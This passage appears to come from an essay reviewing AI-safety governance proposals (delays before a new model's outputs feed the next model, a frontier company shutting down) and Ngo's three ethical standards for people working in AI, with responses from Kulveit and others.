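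The rule would be easier to check if it specified how the results may be used. Anthropic could bar anything the new model produces in those 14 days from entering the code or data for the next model. An auditor could verify that from the company's records without knowing anyone's aims.

The length of the wait matters as well. If a company trains one such model every three months, 14 days covers about 15 percent of the time, and its staff can use the previous model meanwhile. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. At 90 days, the same company would always be building its next model with help from the one before last. That would slow any feedback loop considerably, and people who share Toner's concerns could support it more easily than a licence, because it would apply to every developer equally and give no official the power to choose between them. (Amodei's proposals also include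 a power to ban releases, which they would like less.)

*A frontier AI company should shut down* goes much further, arguing that one company, no matter which, should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. By the arithmetic above, the closure itself would cause only a small delay, because somebody else would build the same thing. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the announcement, since people might find it hard to ignore a company that had abandoned hundreds of billions of dollars. It is a gamble, because the company could make the announcement only once, and afterwards would have no models to study and much less influence.

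### Ngo's three standards

*What just happened?* proposes three standards for people who face decisions like these:

1. Act as though you were choosing for many more people than yourself.
2. State which beliefs your decision depends on, and say so publicly when one proves false or you change your mind.
3. Have enough integrity to move away from money, prestige or power sometimes.

Ngo gives several reasons for acting as though you were choosing for many people. Others may copy you, and those who think as you do will often make the same choice independently. He also thinks that underestimating your influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. He compares arguments about marginal impact to an investor who promises to ride a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. That plan depends on what everyone else does, and each person who tries it makes the bubble bigger. Someone who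 acted as though they were choosing for many people would be less likely to join an unethical company to limit its harm, or to race because "we're the good guys".

The standard is hard to apply to jobs, though. If every safety-minded researcher joined an AI company, nobody independent would be left to criticise the companies, but if they all refused, the companies would employ only people who worried less. A rule such as joining only with a written right to speak publicly about safety works better. If every safety-minded applicant insisted on that, companies would find it hard to refuse.

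Stating beliefs in advance is much easier. Christiano could name the events that would make him leave OpenAI's board. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, and a list of requirements fixed in November would let outsiders judge whether it should be satisfied. Ngo commits to the view that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it, and he asks readers to notice if he drops this view without explanation. He prefers statements by individuals because nobody in particular answers for what a group has said, which is also a problem for a letter with 1,224 signatures.

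Giving up money and status is the most demanding of the three. Coxon did so two months before his shares would have started to vest. Ngo gives Christiano and Irving only some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another.

Kulveit doubts that most people can live this way for long. He thinks that money and status gradually change what people believe, until the rewarding choice seems right too. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people find better justifications. Those who resist often do so by letting fear of catastrophe override everything else they want, which he considers unhealthy and bad for original thinking. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to make sacrifices.

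One commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but isn't tempted because he would much rather not die. Kulveit accepts that a few dozen people he knows can reason like this. Ngo says he is writing mainly for such people, since a few leaders with high standards make it easier for others to improve. He concedes that he is recommending sacrifice while having money and prestige that he owes partly to OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of him.

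Kulveit is probably right about most people, which is a reason to make good conduct less expensive. A funder could offer a year's salary to anyone who leaves an AI company over safety. That offer alone would reward people for taking the job first, so the funder should also make it to people who turn down such a job, and ask to see the company's written job offer.
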